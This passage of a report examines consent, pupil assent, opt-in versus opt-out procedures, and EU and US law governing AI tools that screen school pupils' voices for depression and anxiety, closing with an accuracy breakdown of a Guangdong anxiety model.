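| The Guangdong recordings, as published | Schools, education bureaus and pupils | Approval, and pupils' consent with guidance from teachers or social workers | Not reported |

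## The child's own agreement and the effect of how consent is asked

Qin and colleagues report that the Guangdong pupils gave their own agreement. Ethics boards call this assent, and they usually want it in addition to a guardian's consent. US federal rules on research with children define assent as "affirmative agreement" and add that a mere failure to object doesn't count. So even if her parents have signed a consent form, a pupil who puts on the headphones and starts answering hasn't assented until someone has asked her and she has said yes.

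Researchers can ask both the guardian and the child even in a large collection. *AdoDAS* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes video recordings of 6,000 pupils from ten schools, collected by a team led from Southeast University in Nanjing. Guardians gave written consent and the pupils assented. Each pupil read a passage aloud and then talked about the previous day, a happy memory and a sad one. The paper doesn't report how many families or pupils refused, which would be more useful to a school than the total number recorded.

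### When a child can decide alone

A child's assent normally adds to a guardian's permission rather than replacing it. English law has a test for when the child's decision is enough by itself, which comes from a case about contraception. In 1980 the health department told doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could advise girls under 16 without involving their parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, challenged this guidance in court, and in 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to grasp fully what the doctor proposes.

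The Gillick test sets no fixed age and applies to one child and one decision at a time, so the same thirteen-year-old may be able to agree to a chat with the school nurse but not to a course of medication. For a screening, someone would have to check whether the pupil can explain in her own words what the application records, who will learn her score, what happens if she is flagged and what she might lose by agreeing. A nine-item form is fairly easy to understand, but many adults would struggle to understand software that estimates depression from a voice.

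The test is also harder to apply in a school than in a consulting room, where a doctor can judge the one patient in front of her. A school can't assess hundreds of pupils individually before a screening session, so whole-school programmes tend to use fixed ages. English statute treats consent to medical treatment given at 16 or 17 as equivalent to an adult's, and researchers often use 16 as their threshold too. *Developing a Web-Based App to Assess Mental Health Difficulties* (Burn, Ford and colleagues, 2022) describes a Cambridge study of a school screening app that sought parents' consent for pupils under 16. American researchers commonly seek parents' consent until pupils turn 18, while China's data protection law requires a guardian's consent only below 14.

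Gillick mainly concerns a competent minor's ability to consent to treatment. In the early 1990s, English appeal judges held that a parent or a court can still authorise treatment that a competent minor refuses. The patients in those cases were seriously ill, one of them with anorexia. A routine questionnaire is far less urgent, so a school would struggle to justify screening a mature pupil who objects, even if a parent has signed a consent form.

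### Saying no in front of a teacher

It is hard for a pupil to refuse in class. She may want to please the teacher or fear the consequences, as the US education department's letter of August 2026 points out. Her classmates can also see whether she is typing, and if she is the only one who isn't, they may wonder what she is hiding. If the request is a page on a screen with a button, she is used to pressing such buttons on websites without reading. In the Japanese study *Addressing the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues of Healthtech in Education*, Sumiya, Nishimura and colleagues (2025) warn that consent and assent in schools can become merely procedural when nobody explains things at the child's level.

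There is little direct evidence on how many pupils agree against their will, but a Dutch study offers an indirect clue. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, followed 691 pupils in a classroom survey about alcohol. Pupils aged 16 and over could decide for themselves, and older pupils were more likely to be missing from the next round. The researchers suspect that some of them didn't want to take part and were now free to say so. This is a plausible guess, but they couldn't separate these pupils from those whose parents hadn't agreed.

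Counting refusals gives schools a rough check on whether pupils feel free to say no. Rapee, Kuhnert and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening*, surveyed 6,228 pupils in 15 Sydney schools, in class groups with a teacher supervising. Nearly 23% either disagreed that schools should check on pupils' emotional health or had no opinion. If 300 similar pupils all press "I agree" when asked for consent, pressure is at least as likely an explanation as enthusiasm.

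Pupils who can't openly refuse screening can still avoid it by giving false or minimal answers. *A qualitative analysis of participant experiences with universal school-based depression screening* (Sekhar, Hivner and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with people from schools that had taken part in SHIELD, a trial of PHQ-9 screening in Pennsylvania high schools. Staff said that some pupils may have answered dishonestly once they understood that certain answers would get them called to the office. A boy who ticks "not at all" nine times to be left alone scores 0, and the school records him as healthy. If he could decline, the school would at least know that it hadn't screened him. With a voice application, a pupil might mumble or give one-word answers instead. Some of the interviews that Qin and colleagues discarded may have come from pupils who saw no other way to decline.

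A school can make refusal easier with little effort. It can explain the screening the day before, so that pupils don't have to decide on the spot. Someone other than the class teacher can ask for their agreement. Pupils who decline can do a reading task on the same device, so that classmates can't easily tell who refused.

Pupils who do the screening at home are also away from their teacher and classmates. Most of the pupils who tried Artemis-A, the app in the Cambridge study, chose to do it at home for privacy, and one said they would "feel a lot safer" there. But a mental health professional in the same study pointed out that school is the most stable part of the day for many vulnerable pupils. A child whose parents are the problem may also not want to disclose it at home. Offering both places is better than choosing one for everyone.

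### What the request has to tell a pupil

A pupil can only agree to what she knows about, and the first thing to explain is the recording. She should be told that the application keeps a recording of her voice and that software analyses how she speaks as well as what she says. On a paper form she decides what to reveal, but Sumiya and colleagues point out that a system reading faces or voices may pick up feelings that a pupil never meant to disclose. She doesn't need a technical explanation of the AI. In *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, a 2026 focus group study, participants wanted to know whether their care involved AI but didn't demand detailed explanations.

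A pupil should also know roughly what the questions are. In the Aurora speech study, pupils were asked whether anything had been bothering them lately. That's a reasonable question, but they should hear it before recording starts.

Pupils care a great deal about who will see their results. Burn and colleagues gave pupils a short, plain-language privacy summary, which promised that no other teachers would see the results. Some of the pupils wanted that sentence to stand alone and be repeated, and they asked for the name of the staff member who would have access. If a company receives the recording, the sentence is misleading unless it also mentions the company.

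The request for consent should then explain what happens when the screening flags a pupil. The school can't promise complete secrecy, because it has to act if it learns that a pupil is in danger. Pupils in Pennsylvania seem to have worked out during the screening that some answers got pupils sent to the office, which they should have been told beforehand.

Finally, refusing should have no consequences for the pupil. *StageWell* (2026) reports on a pilot in which a team at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School tried out a support chatbot with adolescents. Its consent text, in the English summary, assures families that participation would not affect school evaluation, school management or other personal rights. The idea is right, but the wording covers pupils who take part, and those who decline are the ones who need the reassurance. The school also has to keep the promise, and it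 fails to do so if the class teacher receives a list of pupils who declined, with a suggestion to keep an eye on them.

All of this fits into a notice that a thirteen-year-old could read in a minute:

> We'd like you to fill in a form about how you've felt in the last two weeks, and to answer some questions aloud about school, home and friends. The computer records your voice, and a program analyses what you say and how you say it. Ms Li, the school counsellor, sees your results, but your other teachers don't. If something worries her, she'll talk to you first and then usually to your parents. If she thinks you're in danger, she has to tell someone straight away. Researchers would also like to keep your recording. You can say no to that and still fill in the form. You can skip all of it, or stop halfway. It won't change your marks, and nobody will ask you why.

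### Opt-in, opt-out and who goes missing

How a school asks guardians for consent has a large effect on how many pupils it screens. The Sydney schools used opt-in consent. They announced the screening through their usual channels, such as newsletters, then emailed all caregivers a form and included only the pupils whose form was returned. Most schools reported a return rate of about 60%, but nobody counted the forms sent out, so the exact rate is unknown.

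Participation can be very low, as it was in Aurora. All of the district's roughly 17,000 middle and high school pupils could take part if a parent gave permission. When the University of Denver reported on the study, more than 160 young people had finished, or around 1%, and some of them were already clients of the local mental health agency. This isn't a final response rate, because the team was still recruiting and aimed for at least 700. An open invitation to a whole district is also easier to ignore than a form that a teacher collects. Still, the tool needs to be tested on pupils of all kinds, and the study had reached very few of them.

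Villarreal, Castro-Villarreal, Peterson and three co-authors pooled 38 American studies of school mental health screening. In the first round, 55% of eligible pupils took part where parents had to give permission, compared with 90% where pupils were included unless a parent refused. The schools in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so a change within a single district is more convincing. *Passive versus active parental permission* (Chartier, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2008) reports such a change in a depression screening programme in the Pacific Northwest, with 1,533 pupils enrolled over two years. When the district switched from opt-out to opt-in, participation fell from 85% to 66%.

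Participation fell further among groups of pupils with a higher risk of depression. This is the main argument against opt-in forms, because screening then misses more of the pupils it is meant to find. Participation probably fell further in these groups because circumstances that raise a child's risk, such as having an overstretched parent, also make consent letters more likely to go unread.

In Koning and van der Rijst's Dutch study, only 50.9% of pupils remained after the change to active consent. Those who dropped out drank more on a simple comparison, but when the researchers tested their measures of drinking together in one model, none of them predicted who was missing. The missing pupils were older, more often girls, and somewhat better educated, which isn't the usual profile of a young drinker at risk. Koning and van der Rijst suggest that some parents, particularly of girls, were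 shielding their children from the questions. The study was about alcohol, but the same pattern in a mood screening would be worrying because depression is more common in teenage girls than in boys.

*Parent‐led CBT delivered via online and telephone support alongside usual school practice* tested cognitive behavioural therapy delivered by parents to young children at risk of anxiety disorders. The researchers expected 50% of children to take part in the screening, but only 15% did. Half of the children screened qualified for the trial, which suggests that families who were already worried came forward. Poverty also seems to have kept some families out, since a mean of 18 children were screened at each school with above-average deprivation, against 30 at each of the other schools.

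Most parents who don't return a consent form aren't refusing. *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* cites an earlier study by Ellickson and Hawes, who followed up parents who hadn't responded and found that non-response was about ten times more likely to mean agreement than refusal. *Reasons for non-participation of children and adolescents* reports the reasons pupils gave. Of 534 German pupils who didn't take part in a mental health project, 32.8% said they hadn't given the form back to the teacher, and more than half said the topic didn't concern them. Pupils could choose several reasons.

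Opt-out consent makes the opposite mistake of counting some parents as having agreed when they never made a choice, and it's harder to tell how often this happens. Sekhar and colleagues interviewed four parents and seven adolescents from SHIELD, which used opt-out consent. They remembered so little about the forms or the screening that the researchers had to rewrite their interview questions. Nobody was angry about the process. People forget uneventful paperwork, and the interviews took place a year or more after most of the screening, so this doesn't prove that parents never read the letter. Still, if a parent can't remember the form, it's hard to be confident that she made a choice.

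As a rough calculation, suppose that 16 of every 100 families object to screening. *Parent Views on School-Based Depression Screening*, a national survey, found that 15.9% of American parents thought schools shouldn't screen at all. With an opt-in, on Villarreal and colleagues' figures, 55 children take part. If all the objectors are among the other 45, then 29 children miss the screening although their parents don't object to it. With an opt-out, ten children stay out. Even if all ten have objecting parents, the school screens six others against their parents' views. Real numbers will differ, because pupils are also absent or refuse for themselves, and an opinion about school screening in general isn't a decision about one's own child.

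The opt-out leads to fewer mistakes, 6 against 29, but they are harder to reverse. A school can go back to the 29 families the next week, though one of those children may have needed help sooner. It can't undo having asked a child a question, and it may not be able to get a recording back from a company's server. Where the law leaves a choice, an opt-out seems defensible for a short questionnaire that a school counsellor scores and follows up, but much harder to defend for a voice recording that leaves the school.

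Schools don't have to pick one of the two in its pure form:

- *Insist on an answer.* Koning and van der Rijst mention an earlier study in which parents had to respond one way or the other, and the response rate was 85%. That is close to what an opt-out achieves, and every answer is a real one. It takes staff time, since someone has to chase the rest.
- *Ask for a receipt.* *Observational research with adolescents* proposes that parents confirm they have received the information, while silence on the question itself still counts as agreement. This removes the lost letter from the problem.
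- *Combine a parent's opt-out with a pupil's yes.* The SMART Schools Study, which *Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research* describes, did this when it evaluated a school policy already in force. Its researchers wanted to respect pupils' autonomy and include more of them. The arrangement depends on pupils being able to say no, so everything above about the classroom applies to it.

### What parents, staff and pupils want

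Most parents favour screening when asked. *Parental willingness and influencing factors for school-based mental health screening* found that 2,569 of 2,872 parents in eastern China (89%) were willing to have their child screened at school. That is far above the share of consent forms returned in a typical opt-in programme. It also weakens the practical case for leaving Chinese guardians out of the decision, because few of them would have refused.

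British parents seem relaxed about how consent is asked. Soneson, Childs-Fegredo and colleagues (2018), in *Acceptability of screening for mental health difficulties in primary schools*, analysed questionnaires from 260 parents at four primary schools, mostly in deprived areas. Opt-in consent was supported by 72% and opt-out by 80%, so many parents accepted both. They probably cared more about being asked at all. Screening was seen as helpful by 82% and harmful by 13%, and some parents worried that children would tell adults what the adults wanted to hear.

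In a later study, *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification* (Soneson, Burn and colleagues, 2022), panels of parents, school staff and researchers rated possible features of a primary school programme, then rated them again after seeing how the others had voted. All three panels favoured opt-out consent. The paper also reports objections, including that an opt-out may go against the principle of informed consent and that active consent is a family's main protection against the risks of screening. Only 42 people completed the second round, and none of them was a pupil.

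Pupils' views are harder to learn, partly because of the consent process. Most of the Sydney pupils supported screening, and 70.9% said the questions hadn't upset them at all. But all of these pupils had agreed to take part, and their caregivers had returned the consent form. The roughly 40% who didn't take part might have answered differently.

*'It is just a prediction; it's, like, not fact'* (Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in the UK aged 16 to 25 about AI tools that estimate someone's future risk of depression or anxiety from sources such as medical records, questionnaires and phone data. Participants were open to the idea but sceptical of the tools, and raised concerns about ethics, privacy and accuracy. They wanted a say in whether they were involved, and they wanted a person to be part of the process. Their views are only a rough guide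 to those of a thirteen-year-old flagged by a screening tool, because their average age was 21, the study excluded anyone in acute distress, and none of them had been shown a risk score.

Some of them thought that a high score would be a heavy burden, but the younger pupils who tried Artemis-A liked getting their result immediately, and one described it as a weight off the shoulders. Agreeing to be screened is evidently separate from wanting to know the score, so a school could ask pupils about each.

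### Pupils' privacy and parents' right to know

The sharpest disagreement is over what parents should be told. In the British survey, 94% of parents wanted individual feedback on their child, and in the American survey, 93.2% wanted to know about a positive result. Parents have good reason to want this information because they are legally responsible for the child, they know things about the family that no questionnaire covers, and a younger child is unlikely to get treatment without them.

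The pupils Sekhar and colleagues interviewed were comfortable with a school counsellor having their results, but much less comfortable with their parents having them. Some would have told a sibling or a teacher first. Most accepted that their parents would eventually find out, but they wanted to know before their parents did and to talk it over with school staff. In the Artemis-A groups, participants of every kind, including parents, wanted to keep parents' involvement to a minimum except in a crisis. Only nine parents took part, though, and it's easier to favour privacy for children in general than for one's own child.

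A rule that parents must always be told at once can defeat itself, because a girl who expects her parents to hear her answers that evening may leave out what she doesn't want them to know. Telling her first delays the news to her parents by perhaps a day and probably makes her answers more honest. If she wants the result kept from them altogether, that is a bigger request, and how much weight it deserves depends on her age. Hiding an eleven-year-old's flagged result from her parents is hard to defend unless the danger is at home, in which case child protection staff should decide. In England, a sixteen-year-old can consent to treatment herself, so the school has good reason to ask her before it phones anyone. American schools have less freedom here because recent rulings and federal letters have favored parents.

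Participants in Burn and colleagues' study suggested that schools collect parents' opt-in consent when a pupil joins the school or at the start of each year. Yearly consent is better, because a signature from when a child was eleven is weak evidence that her parents would agree to a voice recording at fifteen, possibly by a company that didn't exist when they signed.

### When the guardian says no

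Sumiya and colleagues set out to list the questions a school should settle before it uses health technology. The group included developers, a teacher, a school counsellor and university researchers. They started from 101 concerns about educational technology in general, dropped those that didn't fit, and ended with 52 under eight headings. These are the ones on consent, with a related one from the heading on rights:

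- Does the school need the guardian's informed consent, and if so, does it also ask for the pupil's assent?
- Does the information that families receive include an assessment of the risks?
- If a guardian hasn't consented, does the pupil learn of it?
- Should the school use an opt-out?
- Do pupils read their teachers' faces and attitudes and then urge their guardians to agree?
- Does the school recognise a right not to be evaluated by the technology?

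Parents and pupils can feel pressure that a consent form doesn't record, even when no teacher presses a parent to sign. For example, a pupil notices from her teacher's face that the teacher would like every form returned, so she asks her mother to sign. The mother signs because her daughter seems to want it, and each believes the other made the choice. A class prize for returning forms would make this worse, and so would a wall chart tracking returns.

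Sumiya and colleagues lean towards giving pupils the right to refuse evaluation, because forcing an assessment on them can itself cause distress. They also recognise that a school may then overlook someone who needs help, so they suggest preparing a procedure and an alternative for pupils who decline. A standing offer to the whole class to talk to the counsellor would provide an alternative without singling anyone out.

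They leave open what a school should do when a pupil wants screening that her guardian has refused. Letting her take part puts her interests first and spares her from being the one child left out, but it can damage trust within the family and would be unlawful in many places. Telling her about the refusal may start a quarrel at home, while hiding it is hard to reconcile with being open with her. Japanese law has clear rules on consent for extra items in physical check-ups but none for this technology, so it doesn't settle the matter. In England, the Gillick test would let a mature pupil consent to see a counsellor herself, and schools elsewhere can usually arrange something similar. A school can respect the guardian's refusal of the software and still have someone ask the pupil how she is.

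## Laws on inferring a pupil's emotional state from the voice

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)). The ban has no exception for consent, so a school that screens pupils' voices can break the law even if every guardian and pupil has agreed. EU legislators do write such exceptions when they want them. For example, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on software that makes sexual images of identifiable people, but limited it to images made without the person's consent.

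The ban on inferring emotions has applied since 2 February 2025 to the company that supplies the software and to the school that uses it. A large company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies such as state schools.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest account of how to read the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but national regulators rely on them. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, summarises the guidelines.

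### What has to be true for the ban to apply

The software must be an AI system, which under the Act means software that infers from its input how to produce a prediction or another output. A network trained on thousands of recordings plainly qualifies. Someone must also supply or use the system. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. It also exempts development work before a product reaches the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. A European university could therefore probably collect recordings as the Guangdong team did and train a model on them without breaching Article 5. Neither exemption would cover a school that ran the finished model on its pupils.

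The ban applies only to systems that infer emotions. The Act's preamble gives happiness, sadness, anger and shame among its examples, and the Commission says the term should be read broadly, so that nobody can avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Merely detecting that a pupil is smiling or whispering is allowed, but inferring from her whisper that she is sad is not.

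The European Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act as covering only systems that infer emotions from biometric data. The article doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban has much the same scope as the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. A court could read the article literally and apply the ban to the analysis of text too. That seems unlikely, because the preamble gives the dangers of inferring emotions from biometric data as the reason for the ban.

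For the ban to apply, the system must be used in an educational institution. This covers public and private schools, pupils of any age, and teaching online as well as in person. In the Commission's example, someone may privately use a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. A school therefore can't avoid the ban by letting pupils log in from home. Making the screening voluntary probably wouldn't avoid it either, since the preamble refers to situations "related to" education, which would fit a session the school organises.

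### Why the ban covers schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans emotion inference only in work and education, so it doesn't stop a call centre from analysing its customers' voices for anger. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page reproduces the preamble's reasons for this limit. The science is weak because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies, so the systems have limited reliability. Pupils and employees also have less power than the institution using the system, so a wrong result could lead to unfair treatment.

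The scientific objection is about the present state of the technology, so it could weaken. It also applies more strongly to tools that infer passing emotions than to those that detect depression. Researchers can at least compare a depression model's results with a questionnaire or a clinician's assessment, but they cannot look up whether a boy was really sad at 10.15. The objection from power doesn't depend on accuracy. A program that read pupils' feelings perfectly would arguably be worse, because pupils could no longer hide their unhappiness from their school.

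### A questionnaire, a transcript and the sound of a voice

A PHQ-9 completed on a screen falls outside the ban because adding up nine numbers isn't AI and ticked answers aren't biometric data. But the Commission treats the way a person types as biometric, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, also mention click patterns. An application that learned from how long a pupil hesitated over the item on self-harm could therefore fall under the ban, even if the pupil never spoke.

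The law is less clear when a speech recogniser transcribes a pupil's spoken answers and a language model estimates from the text alone whether she is depressed. The 2025 guidelines exempt AI that infers emotions from written text, because text isn't biometric data. Their example is software that judges the tone of an article, which is much less personal than a thirteen-year-old's account of her parents' divorce. But the exemption would clearly apply if the pupil had typed the same words herself, and it would be odd to treat a transcript differently.

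A transcript-only tool might still fall under the ban, because the words exist only after software has processed the pupil's voice. The 2026 draft also uses "typed" text where the 2025 guidelines had "written", though nothing in it suggests that the change is meant to exclude transcripts. The draft treats several AI components that serve one purpose as a single system, so that a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting its software in two. If regulators applied the same logic to the ban, they would treat the tool as one system that takes in a voice and puts out a flag. On balance, a transcript-only tool probably escapes the ban, provided that the transcript contains only words. Some speech recognisers also mark pauses and timing, which describe how the pupil speaks and would weaken the case for exempting the tool.

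A developer might lose little by dropping the sound, since words accounted for most of the variation in the Cincinnati app. The benefit to the pupil is less clear, because the ban would stop software from analysing a tremor in her voice but not what she said about her father.

A model that uses pitch, pauses or loudness is using biometric data, even if it also analyses words, like the one trained on the Guangdong recordings. The Commission includes the voice in its examples of biometric data and considers it illegal for a call centre to track its own staff's anger by voice. Whether the law prohibits these screening tools depends on whether depression counts as an emotion and whether the medical exception applies.

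### Emotion, mood or illness

A company could argue that its product is outside the ban because it detects depression, which is an illness. The Commission writes that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition, and the Bundesnetzagentur lists illness with fatigue among the physical states the ban doesn't cover. Psychologists also tend to distinguish an emotion, which is a fairly brief reaction to something, from a mood, which lasts longer and may have no particular cause. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines make this distinction, so it remains unclear whether the ban covers mood detection.

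But the Commission writes that a system "intended to detect burnout or depression at the workplace or in education institutions" doesn't fall under the medical exception and remains prohibited. Since the ban covers only systems that infer emotions, the Commission evidently counts detecting depression as inferring emotions. Elsewhere in the guidelines it lists depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition.

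These passages are consistent if "sick" means physically sick, which is the most natural reading of the preamble's wording on physical states. This reading also seems to fit the technology better. A program that detects depression from a voice is responding to something like sadness or lack of energy, and the clinical label comes afterwards. The PHQ-9 blurs the distinction, because low mood and feeling like a failure are close to emotions while poor sleep and poor appetite aren't. A network trained only to predict whether the total score passes the cut-off doesn't show which of these symptoms it has detected.

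It is harder for a company to argue that anxiety is not an emotion, because the European Commission names anxiousness as one in an example about software that tracks students' eyes during online exams. A voice model trained on GAD-7 results would therefore be hard to defend as anything other than emotion recognition. At least one vendor takes a similar view of its own software, which estimates anxiety and stress from video of a face. DeepAffex's *EU AI Act Notice* tells customers to treat these functions as emotion recognition when they use them to infer emotions, and not to use them that way in education unless a medical or safety exception is legally available and documented.

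### The medical and safety exceptions

The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General well-being checks don't qualify.

The sentence on depression is an example attached to this point about well-being, and it can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, no AI may detect depression from pupils' voices in a school, even if it is certified. On the looser reading, the Commission meant the monitoring of whole groups, and a certified device used with one pupil for a clinical reason could still be allowed. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines*, a trade press article, goes further and treats hidden purposes as the problem, such as stress monitoring that an employer could use against staff. That reading is too generous because the Commission does not mention secrecy in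 its sentence, so a school that announced its depression check openly would be in the same position as one that hid it.

Screening a whole school by voice fails on either reading. Even for medical reasons, the Commission wants use restricted to what is strictly necessary, with limits on time, scale and the people covered, and an assessment of whether something less intrusive would work. For a model trained to predict PHQ-9 results, the PHQ-9 itself is less intrusive. A company could argue that voice analysis catches pupils who under-report on the form, but it would need clinicians' assessments to support that.

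The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so suicide prevention has a stronger claim to it. Using an app like Cincinnati's in a conversation between a school psychologist and one pupil who has given cause for concern is much easier to defend than recording nine hundred pupils in a week. The Commission would still want an explicit need, suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand, and rules out using the data for anything else. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a suicidal intention may not be an emotion. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, although the Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read it as covering intentions as well.

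The ban on schools doesn't apply to doctors, so it doesn't prevent a hospital psychiatrist from using a voice tool while examining a pupil referred by a counsellor.

### Two definitions of biometric data

Under the GDPR, data about a person's body or behaviour is biometric only if it allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves this requirement out. A few measurements of pitch and pauses that couldn't distinguish a pupil from her classmates may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The European Commission accepts this difference between the two laws in a footnote to the 2025 guidelines.

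The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the AI Act's preamble, biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If the GDPR's definition governed the ban, the ban would not cover emotion recognition that can't identify anyone. This counts against the narrow reading, since the legislators would have banned emotion recognition in schools while exempting many of the systems that do it. The 2026 draft repeats the Commission's view and explains that the Act is meant to cover systems that don't identify anyone.

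For data protection the gap matters less than it might seem, because the GDPR already protects the result as health data.

### The Budapest Bank case

European regulators dealt with voice emotion analysis before the AI Act existed. Budapest Bank ran recordings of its customer service calls through software that estimated the callers' emotions, and used the results to choose which customers to call back. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this breached several of the GDPR's main principles. It fined the bank 250 million forints and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the recordings.

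The bank's employees were on the recordings too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority wanted the bank to weigh their interests separately because staff are subordinate to their employer. Pupils depend on their school in much the same way, and they are children. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data, so the bank lost even without the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data.

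A school would have a weaker legal case than the bank. The bank argued that its legitimate interests outweighed those of the people recorded, but the GDPR doesn't let public authorities rely on that ground when carrying out their tasks. An estimate of depression is also health data, unlike the bank's estimates of annoyance. The case is most relevant to the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR but has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban. The Hungarian decision doesn't bind the British regulator, but a British school that buys a voice tool would have to answer the same objections.

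### What a tool faces if it escapes the ban

A voice tool outside the ban would normally count as "high-risk" AI, which the Act allows under conditions. According to the European Commission's 2026 draft, this category includes any emotion recognition from biometric data that isn't prohibited. It also includes AI that infers people's health from biometric data and sorts them accordingly, such as software that spots early disease from the way patients walk. A company would therefore still have high-risk duties if it persuaded a court that depression is an illness and not an emotion.

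A tool that screens pupils' voices for signs of poor mental health could not easily avoid the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act lets a supplier exempt a system that does only a minor or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people, and sorting pupils by their likely mental health is profiling. Having a counsellor check every flag doesn't change the classification.

The transcript-only design uses no biometric data, and the Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, grading, placement and detecting cheating in exams. Software that flags pupils as sad based on what they said could therefore be neither banned nor high-risk, unless it is a medical device. This looks like a gap, since such a tool can do a pupil most of the harm that a voice model can.

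Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, document the system, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. But the EU postponed these duties in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the date for the existing bans didn't change.

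| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for biometric tools | 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

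Until December 2027, a permitted voice tool in a European school must comply with the GDPR, the duty to inform and any applicable medical device rules, but not yet with the safeguards that the AI Act was supposed to bring.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment of disease, and advertising counts as evidence of that intention. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body must generally check it before it can carry the CE mark. A tool that needs this check is also high-risk under the AI Act, and the EU's 2026 amendments let its maker go through a single assessment under the device rules.

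A company that sells to schools avoids the device rules if it advertises a well-being check, but it loses the medical exception. If it advertises a depression detector instead, it may have a claim to the exception, but it then needs clinical evidence and certification. Certification would still not make it necessary to record every pupil.

### The United States

American federal law has no similar ban. A school that has met the PPRA's consent requirements may analyse pupils' voices. The main regulator of the product itself is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose medical device rules apply to the maker, not the school. As in Europe, software counts as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In 2021, for instance, the FDA authorised Canvas Dx, software from Cognoa that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 5 years whose development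 has already raised concern.

In 2016, Congress removed some health software from the definition of a medical device. One exemption covers software that helps health professionals make decisions, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and the software doesn't analyse a signal or pattern from a device that acquires signals. A voice model that flags depression would probably fail both conditions, and it would also fall outside the exemption if the flag went to a teacher instead of a health professional. A program that only adds up a PHQ-9 score faces less regulatory risk, because the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely make.

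The other relevant exemption covers general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company that sells a voice app for "managing stress" and never mentions depression may therefore avoid FDA regulation. In a European school, the same label would bring the app under the ban.

American definitions of biometric data mostly concern identifying people, so they don't cover inferring emotions from the voice. The federal rules on education records, for example, define a biometric record as one that can be used to recognize a person automatically, which covers a voiceprint but not an estimate of someone's mood.

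Illinois comes closest to the European approach. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". The law is about therapy, so it isn't clear whether it covers a school's screening of all its pupils. An Illinois district considering a voice tool would need to find out, particularly if a licensed social worker would be in charge of the screening.

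## How often the screening is wrong

Parents deciding whether to consent to screening and regulators deciding whether it is necessary both need to know how often it is wrong. A single percentage isn't enough, because the software can flag a pupil who is fine or miss one who isn't, and a tool that rarely makes one of these mistakes may often make the other.

### The Guangdong anxiety test in numbers

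Qin and colleagues kept back 774 of their anxiety interviews to test the model. In this group, 71 pupils had scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 and 703 had scored less. The rates in the paper work out to roughly these numbers of pupils:

| | Over the cut-off | Under the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the pupil | 46 | 91 | 137 |
| Model doesn't flag the pupil | 25 | 612 | 637 |
| Total | 71 | 703 | 774 |

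The usual measures can all be read from this table:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of affected pupils whom the model flags: 46 of 71, or 65%.
- *Specificity* is the share of unaffected pupils whom it doesn't flag: 612 of 703, or 87%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged pupils who are affected: 46 of 137, or 34%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all pupils who are affected, whatever the model does: 71 of 774, or 9%.

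Two out of three flags were false alarms, and the model missed about a third of the pupils who reached the cut-off. "Affected" here means only that a pupil scored 10 or more on a form.

Qin and colleagues also report an accuracy of 85%, the share of all 774 pupils whom the model classed correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be useless for screening, yet it would class 703 of them correctly, or 91%.

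Software can catch more pupils if it flags them more readily. In the same test, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, a general-purpose model that takes recordings as input, caught about 57 of the 71 pupils over the cut-off (80%). It also raised about 204 false alarms, so a school using it would have had to follow up a third of its pupils.

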